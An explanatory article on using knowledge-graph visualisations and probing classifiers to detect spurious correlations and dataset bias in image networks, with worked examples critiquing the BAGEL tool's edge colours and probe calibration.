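# Knowledge-graph visualisation of neural networks for finding spurious correlations and dataset bias

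## What is a spurious correlation, and why look for it inside a network?

Knowledge-graph visualisation of neural networks is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained models have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Its tools draw a network as a graph, a set of labelled points joined by lines. The points stand for classes the network can predict, properties that people can name, or internal parts of the network. Analysts use the graph mainly to look for associations that the network should not depend on.

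A spurious correlation usually means an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a grass detector does well at picking out cows but misses a cow on a beach. A spurious correlation that a trained model uses to make its predictions is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many cases. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

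A correlation can be spurious even if it exists in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes such correlations from those created by data collection. Waterbirds really do appear over water more often than landbirds, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. If every waterbird photograph in a collection carries a photographer's signature, that correlation exists only in the collection. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. For someone sorting birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own appearance is spurious. Dataset bias is a broader term for any uneven association between concepts and classes in the data, whether or not a model learns it. Much of the literature uses these terms loosely, along with "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour", which is named after a horse that seemed to understand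 questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.

### Layers, components and probes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and puts out one score for each class. Between the two lies a chain of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before it:

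f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

Here x is the image and L is the number of layers. In a convolutional layer, the most common kind in image networks, each channel slides a small block of weights across its input and produces a map of numbers, which are large where the local pattern fits the weights and small or zero where it does not. An internal part's activation is the number or map of numbers it outputs for a given image. The last layer turns the previous layer's activations into class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

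A component is any internal part of the network, such as a neuron, a channel, a layer, or a learned feature direction, which is a weighted mixture of activations. A concept is a property that people can name, such as a colour, a texture, an object part or a background. Ordinary training does not ensure that components correspond to concepts. A channel may respond to snow, to both snow and white fur, or to a pattern that has no name.

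Training also does not specify how the network should solve its task. The network receives images and labels, and the training procedure changes the weights to reduce the average error. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, the network can use any feature that lowers the error, and it can learn a shortcut instead of the intended feature because the shortcut is simpler to learn or less noisy in the training data.

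Researchers test whether a layer carries information about a concept by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the layer's activations. If a probe can do this, the concept is decodable from that layer. Alain (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks, without altering the networks, and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. The same procedure works for any labelled property, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it in general form. The researcher runs inputs through the trained model, stores one layer's activations h, pairs them with labels for the property, and trains a second classifier on the pairs. A linear probe predicts g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own parameters and g converts the result into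 probabilities.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The standard example in this field comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. The researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers introduced this flaw deliberately to test whether people could detect it, so the example doesn't show how often such flaws arise by accident.

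A milder, invented version illustrates the ideas better. Suppose a training set holds 100 images of wolves and 100 of huskies, with snow in 90 of the wolf images and 20 of the husky images. An analyst can ask three questions about the snow, each requiring different evidence.

We can check whether snow is associated with wolves in the data by counting images. Snow appears in 90 of the 100 wolf images, a share of 0.90, but the share for husky images is only 0.20. If 90 of the husky images had also shown snow, it would not help tell the two animals apart. The association here is strong enough that labelling every image with snow "wolf" and every other image "husky" would be right for 170 of the 200 images. These counts describe the dataset and would be the same even if no network had ever been trained on it.

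To test whether snow can be decoded from a layer, the analyst labels each image for snow and trains a probe on that layer. Suppose the probe is right on 95% of new images drawn in the same way. This score needs to be compared with a baseline. Always answering "snow" would be right 55% of the time, because 110 of the 200 images contain it. A probe that detected only whether the animal was a wolf would be right about snow 85% of the time (90 snowy wolves and 80 snowless huskies). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property it is supposed to find. One standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. This catches a probe that merely memorises, but not one that detects wolves instead of snow. To catch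 the latter, the analyst needs images in which wolves and snow are not correlated.

Even a sound probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects, because a layer can hold information that no later layer uses. The probe is trained separately from the network, and Belinkov calls the disconnect between them a main limitation of the method. A low probe score is also ambiguous, since the concept may be missing from the layer or present in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

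Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when a concept is changed and all else is held fixed. Suppose a network gives a picture of a husky on bare ground a wolf score of 0.10, and the score rises to 0.65 when an editor paints in snow and leaves the dog alone. If the same happens across most of the 80 snowless husky pictures, the network relies on snow and the correlation is a shortcut. Holding all else fixed is difficult, because painted snow also brightens the lower half of the picture. The classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow, and an analyst would also have to paint in pale sand to tell the two effects apart.

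A feature can be decodable from a network even if the network doesn't rely on it. For example, a network might encode snow in its early layers, along with much else about a scene, but base its classification on the shape of the muzzle. The dataset would be biased and snow would be decodable, but the network would not be using snow as a shortcut.

### Accuracy by group

Ordinary testing may miss a shortcut. Researchers usually split the available images at random into a training set and a test set, so any correlation in one also exists in the other. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere.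 It had learned to use location rather than shape, which no test with the original layout could have revealed.

The correlation between animal and snow is imperfect in the wolf and husky images, so the test set contains some exceptions. It helps to count these separately. The table below gives invented results for two classifiers on 200 test images with the same proportions of snow as the training set.

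| Group | Test images | Correct, classifier that relies on snow | Correct, classifier that ignores snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with snow | 90 | 90 (100%) | 83 (92.2%) |
| Wolf without snow | 10 | 4 (40%) | 9 (90%) |
| Husky with snow | 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| Husky without snow | 80 | 80 (100%) | 74 (92.5%) |
| All images | 200 | 184 (92%) | 184 (92%) |

The averages are identical. Accuracy by class does not reveal the problem either, since the classifier that relies on snow gets 94% of wolves and 90% of huskies right. The problem appears only in the accuracy for each combination of class and background. The average hides it because each group is weighted by its size. Wolves without snow make up 5% of the images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only five percentage points. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical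 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes the same observation about average accuracy, and reports it alongside worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

Real networks show gaps of this size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. This is a planted bias, a spurious correlation put into training data on purpose so that researchers know the right answer. A standard image network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. In a second dataset, of celebrity faces, hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature, and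 the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training images, accuracy in the worst group was at least 99.9% for both datasets. The networks had fitted the exceptions as well as the rule, so comparing groups on the training data would not have revealed the gap.

Those results are from 2019, and training methods have narrowed the gap since. One of them, group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in the same paper, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists its accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.4% for the worst group and 93.5% on average. But group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Another method, JTT, reaches 86.7% on the worst group without using these labels in training, though it still uses them in validation. Both methods therefore require someone to have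 suspected the background beforehand and labelled it in at least part of the data.

Comparing accuracy by group has the same limitation, since it can reveal a reliance on snow only if an analyst has thought of snow and labelled the images for it. If the network relies on a fence or the time of day instead, accuracy split by snow may look fine. A gap between the groups also doesn't prove that the network relies on snow. With only ten images, each one changes the accuracy by ten percentage points, and snowy husky pictures might be harder for an unrelated reason, such as being taken from farther away.

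### From heat maps to graphs

One common way to find possible spurious correlations is the heat map, or saliency map, which marks the parts of an image to which a prediction is most sensitive. The simplest version works back through the network from the class score to compute how much a small change in each pixel would alter that score. A heat map that highlights the ground under a husky is a good hint, but it covers only one picture. The analyst has to look through many maps and guess what the highlighted areas have in common, which could be snow, paleness, or the absence of grass. Barez and colleagues add that such maps show which regions matter but not how the network represents them or uses them from layer to layer, and that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They still regard the methods as useful for triage and debugging.

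These limits motivate the use of graphs. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, argue that explanations of single predictions fall short for finding broader patterns of bias. For each layer, a graph can show "wolf" and "husky" side by side with dozens of concepts around them, and summarise all the images of a class in one line. An analyst might then notice snow without having thought of it first, provided that snow is on the list of concepts. Whether people find more flaws this way in practice is an empirical question.

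The term "knowledge graph" comes from data management, where its definition "remains contentious", according to Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) in *Knowledge Graphs*. They use an inclusive definition, a graph of data whose nodes represent entities of interest and whose edges represent relations between them. For example, an edge labelled "capital of" could join the nodes "Santiago" and "Chile". Here, a knowledge graph means a set of labelled nodes and labelled edges. The edge between Santiago and Chile records a fact, while an edge between "wolf" and "snow" typically carries a measurement, such as 0.90. The meaning of that number depends on whether it measures a frequency in the data, the output of a probe, or a change in the wolf score.

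A class-concept graph links classes to concepts, and each edge has a measured strength of association. Chorna and colleagues' tool BAGEL uses this kind of graph. In a component graph, the nodes are components of the network itself, and the edges represent influence or correlation between them. In *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), for example, the nodes are highly activated neurons and the edges are their most influential connections.

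## How is a graph of classes and concepts built and read?

BAGEL, short for Bias Analysis with a Graph for global Explanation Layers, compares how often a concept appears in a class's images with how strongly the network's activations indicate that concept. It calculates a probability for each and draws an edge between the class and the concept. The edge's colour shows whether the two probabilities fall on the same side of a threshold.

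### From images to probabilities

The analyst first needs a list of concepts and a record of which images contain them. Chorna and colleagues used two datasets that came with such labels, MonuMAI (images of buildings sorted by architectural style) and Derm7pt (images of skin lesions). For their photographs of cats and dogs, huskies and wolves, and two kinds of fox, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. They gave CLIP the concept names as candidate labels without training it on examples of each concept, so any mistakes it makes carry over into later steps.

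The probability of a concept in the data is a simple share:

p_data(c | y) = N(y, c) / N(y)

N(y) is the number of images in class y, and N(y, c) is the number of those that carry the label for concept c.

BAGEL then records each layer's activations for every image and reduces each convolutional channel's map to its average:

ā_u(x) = (1 / |P|) Σ a_u(x, s), summed over all positions s in P

Here a_u(x, s) is the activation of channel u at position s for image x, and |P| is the number of positions. A layer with 512 channels becomes a list of 512 numbers, φ(x), whatever the size of its maps. Averaging lets BAGEL treat convolutional layers like layers without spatial positions, but it discards the location of the pattern. Suppose a channel has a 7 × 7 map and outputs 4.9 at ten positions along the bottom of the picture and zero elsewhere. Its average is 49/49 = 1.0. A second picture that produces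 1.0 at every position has the same average, so a probe could not use this channel to tell a strip of snow from paleness across the whole picture.

For each concept and each layer, BAGEL trains a separate probe by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

q(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds the weights, and b is the intercept. A list of 20 concepts and a network divided into five blocks require 100 probes, one for each concept in each block. Chorna and colleagues penalise large weights to reduce overfitting. They choose the strength of the penalty from four values by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train a probe on part of the data and score it on the rest. They also use "balanced" class weights, which have a large effect on the graph because they make the examples with a rare concept count as much in training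 as the examples without it.

Finally, BAGEL averages the probe's outputs over all the images of a class:

p_model(c | y, ℓ) = (1 / N(y)) Σ q_ℓ(x), summed over the images x of class y

The subscript ℓ marks the layer. Despite the name "model probability", the formula groups images by their true class and doesn't use the network's predictions.

### From probabilities to edges

Every edge runs from a class to a concept and carries one weight per layer, the mean probe output p_model(c | y, ℓ). BAGEL includes the edge if p_data reaches a threshold τ or if p_model reaches it in at least one layer. The default threshold is 0.5. The colours have the following meanings:

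| Edge colour | Share in the data | Mean probe output | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | τ or more | τ or more | The dataset and the model share the bias |
| Blue | τ or more | Below τ | The model has not learned a bias in the dataset |
| Red | Below τ | τ or more | The model has a bias that the dataset lacks |
| Light grey | Below τ | Below τ | The association is weak or irrelevant |

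The width of an edge is proportional to its largest mean probe output across all layers. Class nodes are orange, and concept nodes are coloured by category, such as texture, object part or material.

In the interface, an analyst can change the threshold, move from layer to layer, and restrict the view to particular classes or categories of concept. BAGEL also produces a plot of each concept's probability from the early layers to the late ones. It measures the overall agreement between dataset and layer with two scores. The weighted F1 score applies the threshold to both sets of probabilities and compares the resulting lists of concepts. It combines precision, the share of concepts on the model's list that are also on the dataset's, with recall, the share of concepts on the dataset's list that are also on the model's:

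F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The second score, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities directly:

JS = √( ½ KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_model ‖ m) ), where m = ½ (p_data + p_model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A JS score of zero means that the distributions for the dataset and the layer are identical.

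### Edges for the snow example

The invented dataset of 100 wolves and 100 huskies has snow in 90 of the wolf images and 20 of the husky images, so p_data is 0.90 for wolves and 0.20 for huskies. Suppose that a probe on a middle layer gives 0.95 for every image with snow and 0.05 for every image without it. The model probabilities are:

wolf: (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.86

husky: (20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.23

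At the default threshold, the edge between "wolf" and "snow" is green and the edge between "husky" and "snow" is light grey. Suppose an early layer encodes snow less clearly, so its probe outputs 0.60 for images with snow and 0.40 for images without it. The mean outputs become 0.58 for wolves and 0.44 for huskies, and the edge colours stay the same.

Moving the threshold changes the colours of some edges. At 0.40, the early layer's edge between "husky" and "snow" turns red, because 0.44 passes the threshold but 0.20 does not. The analyst would read this as a bias that the model has and the dataset lacks, although the probe was only unsure about snow. At 0.87, the middle layer's edge between "wolf" and "snow" turns blue, because 0.90 passes but 0.86 does not. The F1 score would count that as a full disagreement, but the JS score for the same pair is only about 0.04, if we treat snow as a distribution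 with two outcomes and use natural logarithms.

### Foxes, huskies and wolves

Chorna and colleagues illustrate their method with two graphs. One shows the third residual layer of ResNet50, a common image network, trained to separate red foxes from kit foxes. Most edges are green. The edges for "grassland" and "white underside" are blue, which the researchers interpret as a bias in the data that the model has not fully learned. The edges for "brown" and "forest" are red, which they suggest may mean the model puts too much emphasis on colour and environment, possibly because of spurious correlations it learned in training.

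The other graph shows the last dense block of DenseNet121, another image network, trained on huskies and wolves. Its red edges lead to "forest", "mountain" and "wood". The researchers take this to mean that the network associates these backgrounds with one of the classes, perhaps wolves, and may have overfitted to the surroundings in the training pictures.

The interpretations are plausible and cautiously worded, but hard to check. The appendix lists the concepts for each dataset, and the lists for foxes and for huskies and wolves contain physical traits such as "tan fur" and "long muzzle". None of the four concepts with red edges is in those lists, so the example graphs must use some other list. The two graphs also come with no test of whether changing the background would change the networks' predictions.

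### What an edge leaves out

Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a concept in a layer does not confirm that the network uses it in its decisions. Applying the formulas to more invented numbers, which goes beyond their paper, reveals other problems.

The graph has no nodes for channels or layers and no edges between concepts, although the framework is described as revealing circuits and the flow of information. The only information about the inside of the network is one weight per layer on each edge. A weight of 0.86 for snow could come from one channel that responds strongly to snow or from 200 that each respond slightly. The graph also does not connect the snow information in one layer to that in the next. Because the calculation does not use the network's class scores, an edge cannot show whether the network relies on a concept to predict a class.

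Another problem is that each edge describes only one class. If 95% of wolf images and 95% of husky images show fur, "fur" gets two strong green edges, at least in a layer whose probe detects it well, even though fur doesn't help to tell the animals apart. Suppose that rocks appear in 45 of the 100 wolf images and 5 of the 100 husky images. Labelling every rocky picture "wolf" would be right for 45 pictures out of 50, but the data alone would not produce an edge for rocks because neither class's share reaches the default threshold of 0.5. Chorna and colleagues define dataset bias as a disproportionate association between a concept and particular classes. Identifying it requires comparing classes, which p(c | y) alone does not do.

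The colour rules are also ambiguous when a network has more than one layer, because the formal definitions of green, blue and red all say "for some ℓ". Suppose sky appears in 60% of the husky images, and the mean probe output for sky in those images is 0.59 in a middle layer and 0.33 in a late one. The edge is green because the middle layer passes the threshold, but it is also blue because the late layer fails. Choosing one layer settles the colour, but the width always depends on the largest value, so an analyst viewing the late layer would see a blue edge drawn at the width for 0.59.

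### Why rare concepts get red edges

Red edges are supposed to mark biases that the model has added, so they matter most to someone looking for hidden flaws. But balanced class weights can produce red edges from a layer that contains no information about the concept.

The terms Chorna and colleagues use for their probe settings match those of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, the "balanced" option weights each example by the total number of examples divided by the number of classes times the size of the example's own class. For a probe, the two classes are the images with the concept and the images without it. If 20 of 200 images show a forest, the weights are:

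with forest: 200 / (2 × 20) = 5

without forest: 200 / (2 × 180) ≈ 0.56

Both groups now have a total weight of 100. If the layer contains no information about forests, the probe can do no better than give every image the same output q. Its training loss is then

−100 ln q − 100 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.5. A concept in 10% of the images therefore gets a model probability of 0.5 for every class. Since the rule requires only that a probability be at least τ, this is enough for a red edge to both "wolf" and "husky". Penalising the intercept, as the solver in BAGEL does, would not lower this figure, because an intercept of zero also gives 0.5. With real activations, chance patterns would move the output slightly, so some of these edges would appear and others would not. Without balanced weights, the best constant output would be 0.10, well below the threshold.

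The same thing can happen when a layer encodes the animal but nothing about its surroundings. Let 14 of the forest pictures show wolves and 6 show huskies. The probe can then give one output for wolves and another for huskies. Ignoring the penalty, its best output q for a class satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − π) / π]

where p is the concept's share in that class and π its share in the whole dataset. With π = 0.10, the last factor is 9. A wolf share of 0.14 becomes 0.59, and a husky share of 0.06 becomes 0.36. The table compares this layer with one that contains no useful information and with one that encodes forests clearly.

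| What the layer encodes | Balanced probe, wolf / husky | Unweighted probe, wolf / husky | Red edges with balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither animal nor forest | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.10 | Both classes |
| The animal only | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.14 / 0.06 | Wolf |
| Forest, with near-perfect clarity | about 0.14 / 0.06 | about 0.14 / 0.06 | None |

So the layer that encodes forests best is the only one without a red edge. The equation also shows that, when a layer encodes only the class, q exceeds 0.5 whenever p is greater than π, however rare the concept is. With two classes of equal size, any difference in a concept's frequency between them puts one class above the threshold. The resulting red edge reflects an uneven association in the dataset, the opposite of what it is meant to show.

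Blue edges can arise in the same way. Suppose sky appears in 90% of wolf images and 60% of husky images, so π is 0.75. In a layer that encodes only the animal, a balanced probe gives huskies 0.33, the late-layer value in the sky example above. The edge between "husky" and "sky" is blue even though most husky images contain sky.

This offers another explanation for the edges in DenseNet121. Its last dense block is close to the output, where the animal should be easy to detect. If forests, mountains and wood were each slightly more common in pictures of one class but present in fewer than half of them, balanced probes could give these concepts red edges even if the network had learned nothing about backgrounds. We can't tell from the published colours which explanation is right.

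It also affects the plots of concepts across layers. For cat images in a network called VGG, Chorna and colleagues report that the early layers mix concepts, while the final layer raises the probabilities of relevant concepts and lowers those of irrelevant ones. They interpret this as the network filtering concepts. But the pattern could appear without any filtering of individual concepts, because classes generally become easier to separate in deeper layers, as Alain found. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 10% of the cats and 60% of the dogs are labelled "floppy-eared". For cat images, a balanced probe gives this label a probability of 0.50 in a layer with no information, and about 0.17 in a layer that separates cats from dogs perfectly but encodes nothing about ears.

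### Evidence from other probes

A layer that encodes only the animal is an extreme case, but experiments show that probes do use correlated features in place of the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe tested on a representation that contained the feature needed for the network's main task but not the concept. When the main-task and concept labels were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, correctly suggesting that the concept was missing. Its accuracy rose as the labels became more correlated, although the concept was still absent.

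Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a similar effect in ResNet50 with 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. They first trained an ordinary probe for each object on 50 images with it and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, replacing the images of the object with false positives, which were images without the object that the first probe had wrongly accepted. On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average. The second probes, trained without any images of the object, were still right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

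The two kinds of probe also relied on similar directions in the layer, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Ordinary probes for two related objects, a sink and a toilet, scored only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. They got better results from probes that ignored where an object appeared but used information about which parts of the image belonged to it. BAGEL's averaging of each map removes most information about position, but it also prevents the probe from matching a concept to a region.

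The distortion from balancing is well documented outside image recognition. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data from 2,695 patients, 518 of whom had malignant tumours. They balanced the data by discarding cases from the larger group, duplicating cases from the smaller one, or creating artificial cases for it. All three methods made the models strongly overestimate the risk of cancer.

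Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the error with a calibration intercept, the amount by which a prediction's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), must change to be right on average. The intercept was close to zero without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The study did not test class weights, but giving an example five times the weight has the same effect on the training loss as including it five times. For the forest pictures, the formula predicts a correction of −ln(2,177 / 518), or about −1.44, which is within the range measured in the study.

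Balancing made little difference to how well the models ranked patients by risk. This matters for BAGEL because Chorna and colleagues choose the strength of the probe's penalty by average precision, which depends only on the order in which the probe ranks images. A probe can therefore have high average precision even if its probabilities are far too high.

### Checks that would help

The easiest improvement is to display the difference between classes:

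Δ(c) = p(c | wolf) − p(c | husky)

Fur scores 0, snow 0.70, rocks 0.40 and forests 0.08. With more than two classes, an analyst could subtract the concept's average share in the other classes. The graph should also show the uncertainty in each score. With 100 images per class, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80 for snow and from about 0 to 0.16 for forests, so the difference in forests could be due to chance. These intervals reflect the sampling of images but not errors in the labels.

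Calibrated probes would remove the misleading red edges for rare concepts. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the examples to which a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability near 0.8 should belong to the positive class. One way to calibrate the probe is to train it without balanced weights. Another is to keep the trained probe and refit only its intercept on data with the original proportions, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues did in their simulations. In the forest example, refitting the intercept subtracts ln 9 from the log-odds, which brings 0.50 back to 0.10 and 0.59 back to 0.14.

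An analyst can also fit a curve that converts the probe's outputs into probabilities, preferably using images the probe has not seen. The scikit-learn library offers a smooth S-shaped curve, which suits small samples but can do badly on very unbalanced data. It also offers a more flexible stepped curve, which works well with more than about 1,000 examples but tends to overfit with fewer.

Calibration creates a difficulty of its own, however, because it can make the model probabilities repeat the dataset shares. Let t(x) be 1 if image x shows the concept and 0 if it does not. When logistic regression without penalties or class weights reaches its minimum loss, its outputs satisfy

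Σ (q(x) − t(x)) = 0 and Σ (q(x) − t(x)) φ_u(x) = 0 for every channel u

with both sums running over all the training images. Suppose some weighted sum of the channels, plus a constant, equals 1 for every wolf and 0 for every husky. Combining the equations with the same weights gives

Σ (q(x) − t(x)) = 0, summed over the wolf images only

The mean probe output for wolves is then exactly the share of wolf images with the concept, whether or not the layer encodes that concept. A probe that fits every training image perfectly gives the same result, because its outputs approach 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found such a fit for all 148 of their concepts when they used no penalty. In either case, the graph would contain hardly any red or blue edges, and the green ones would mostly repeat the counts from the dataset.

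The analyst can check whether the layer encodes snow itself by comparing the probe's outputs within a class. In the snow example, the middle layer's probe gives 0.95 for wolves in snow and 0.05 for wolves without it. A calibrated probe on a layer that encodes only the animal would give 0.90 for both groups. The class averages are similar, at 0.86 and 0.90, but the gap between the two groups of wolves is 0.90 in the middle layer and zero in the animal-only layer. The comparison needs images that were not used to train the probe, and enough exceptions, such as wolves without snow. The example has only ten of these, so the analyst might have to collect more.

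A control network would show whether an edge results from training. The analyst builds a network with the same structure but random weights, trains new probes on its layers, and draws a graph in the same way. Even random channels respond to colour and brightness, so a probe may detect brown fur in an untrained network. If the edge for "brown" is just as strong in the control network, it isn't evidence of a learned bias. Using several random networks would make the comparison more reliable, since any one of them may be unusual.

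The network before its final training would also be a useful control for BAGEL's examples. Chorna and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on each dataset. Their fox, husky and wolf pictures also came from ImageNet. If an edge for "forest" exists before the further training and does not change during it, overfitting to the backgrounds at that stage could not have caused the edge.

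## Where do the concepts come from, and what do they leave out?

Chorna and colleagues took BAGEL's concept labels either from existing annotations or from CLIP. Concepts can also come from an existing knowledge graph. Each source introduces different errors.

### Labels from people and from CLIP

Human annotation is usually the most reliable source, and it can record where a concept appears in an image. The Broden dataset, for example, has 63,305 images with labels for colours, materials, parts and objects. But annotation is expensive. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues point out in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) that the standard collections cover only a small range of possible concepts, and that new labels are especially hard to obtain when a concept is ambiguous, subjective or changing.

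CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores the match by how similar the lists are, so an analyst can try any word. Some researchers also have a language model choose the words to try. Tětková and colleagues criticise this practice because the model's answers are unreliable and hard to reproduce.

The accuracy of these labels depends on the model and the pictures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares labels from several image-text models with expert labels, using precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). On bird photographs with 112 concepts, Grounding DINO exceeded 90% on both, and most of the other models reached at least 53% precision and 58% recall. On celebrity faces, the best model was just above 67% on both. On computer-generated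 pictures of simple shapes, the best model, CLIP, was barely above 30% on both. The paper notes that larger models might do better.

CLIP also tends to give a concept a high score because it is associated with the image's class, even when the concept is absent. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests this by comparing CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept. It reports failure rates of 40–50%, with CLIP often giving the higher score to images without the concept. This error is particularly harmful in a search for spurious correlations. If CLIP has learned to associate wolves with snow, it may give "snow" a high score because the image contains a wolf, and the graph would then show CLIP's association as a property of the dataset.

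*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then use them to predict the class. It reports that concepts learned from image-text models can still be substantially worse than those learned from expert labels, and proposes refining them with a small number of human annotations.

### Concepts from knowledge graphs

General knowledge graphs offer a much larger vocabulary. *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) describes one that connects words and phrases with labelled edges, such as "a net is used for catching fish". WordNet organises more than 100,000 word meanings from broad to narrow. Wikidata has over 100 million items, of which about 23,000 are classes.

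Tětková and colleagues use these graphs to collect examples of a concept. A user who enters "house" chooses whether it means a building, a television drama, a style of music or the United States House of Representatives. The system then shows examples of that meaning. If the examples don't fit, the user can move up to the broader concept "building" or down to the narrower "cottage". WordNet supplies narrower concepts up to two levels down, and the user matches each one to a Wikidata item. The system then searches Wikimedia Commons, a public media archive, for images tagged with that item or one of its subclasses. It takes a random sample of these as positive examples and random unrelated images as negative ones.

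For "cat", this search found 31,158 images, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard labelled dataset. Narrower concepts had far fewer, such as 128 for "tow truck", and the researchers dropped concepts with fewer than 50 images. They trained probes on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. For four of the five concepts they compared, probes trained and tested on Commons images were more accurate than those trained and tested on Pascal VOC.

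The probes were less consistent across collections. In the later layers of an image network that had not been fine-tuned for classification, probes trained on Commons images were right 65–85% of the time on Pascal VOC images. Their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.35 with those of probes trained on Pascal VOC, whereas changing only the negative examples gave 0.7–0.85. So two collections can define noticeably different concepts under the same name. If most Commons photographs of sheep show a meadow, for example, the "sheep" probe may partly detect grass. An analyst can use a knowledge graph to specify which meaning of a word they want, but the images still depend on what contributors photographed and tagged.

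### Network Dissection and commonsense relations

Network Dissection starts with the network's channels and looks for a concept that matches each one. It marks the pixels where a channel is strongly active and compares them with the pixels that annotators labelled with a concept. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU(u, c) = Σ |M_u(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_u(x) ∪ L_c(x)|, with both sums over all images x

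M_u(x) is the set of pixels where channel u is strongly active, and L_c(x) is the set labelled with concept c. If a channel is active on 300 pixels, snow covers 400, and the two areas overlap on 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is high enough. A channel that detects something outside the annotated vocabulary gets either no name or the wrong one.

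In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN*, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo (2024) combined this method with a commonsense graph to find relations between concepts. They applied Network Dissection to the image network ResNet-152 and obtained 162 concepts. For each image, they took the concepts of the ten most active channels in the last convolutional layer, which they call local concepts. They also trained a linear classifier and took the ten most important concepts for each class, which they call global concepts. They then looked up every pair of concepts in CSKG, a graph that merges seven sources, and kept the pairs connected by a single edge.

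An edge in CSKG shows only that people consider two things related. To check whether the network had learned a relation, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo used Visual Genome, a collection of images annotated with how objects relate to each other. They ran images showing the relation through the network and counted it as probably learned if both concepts were among the ten most active channels more than once. On a dataset of 40 human actions, 8% of the 339 global relations and 9% of the 2,495 local ones passed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the figures were 2% of 137 and 3% of 2,176. For "riding a bike", the only relation that passed was that a wheel is part of a bicycle.

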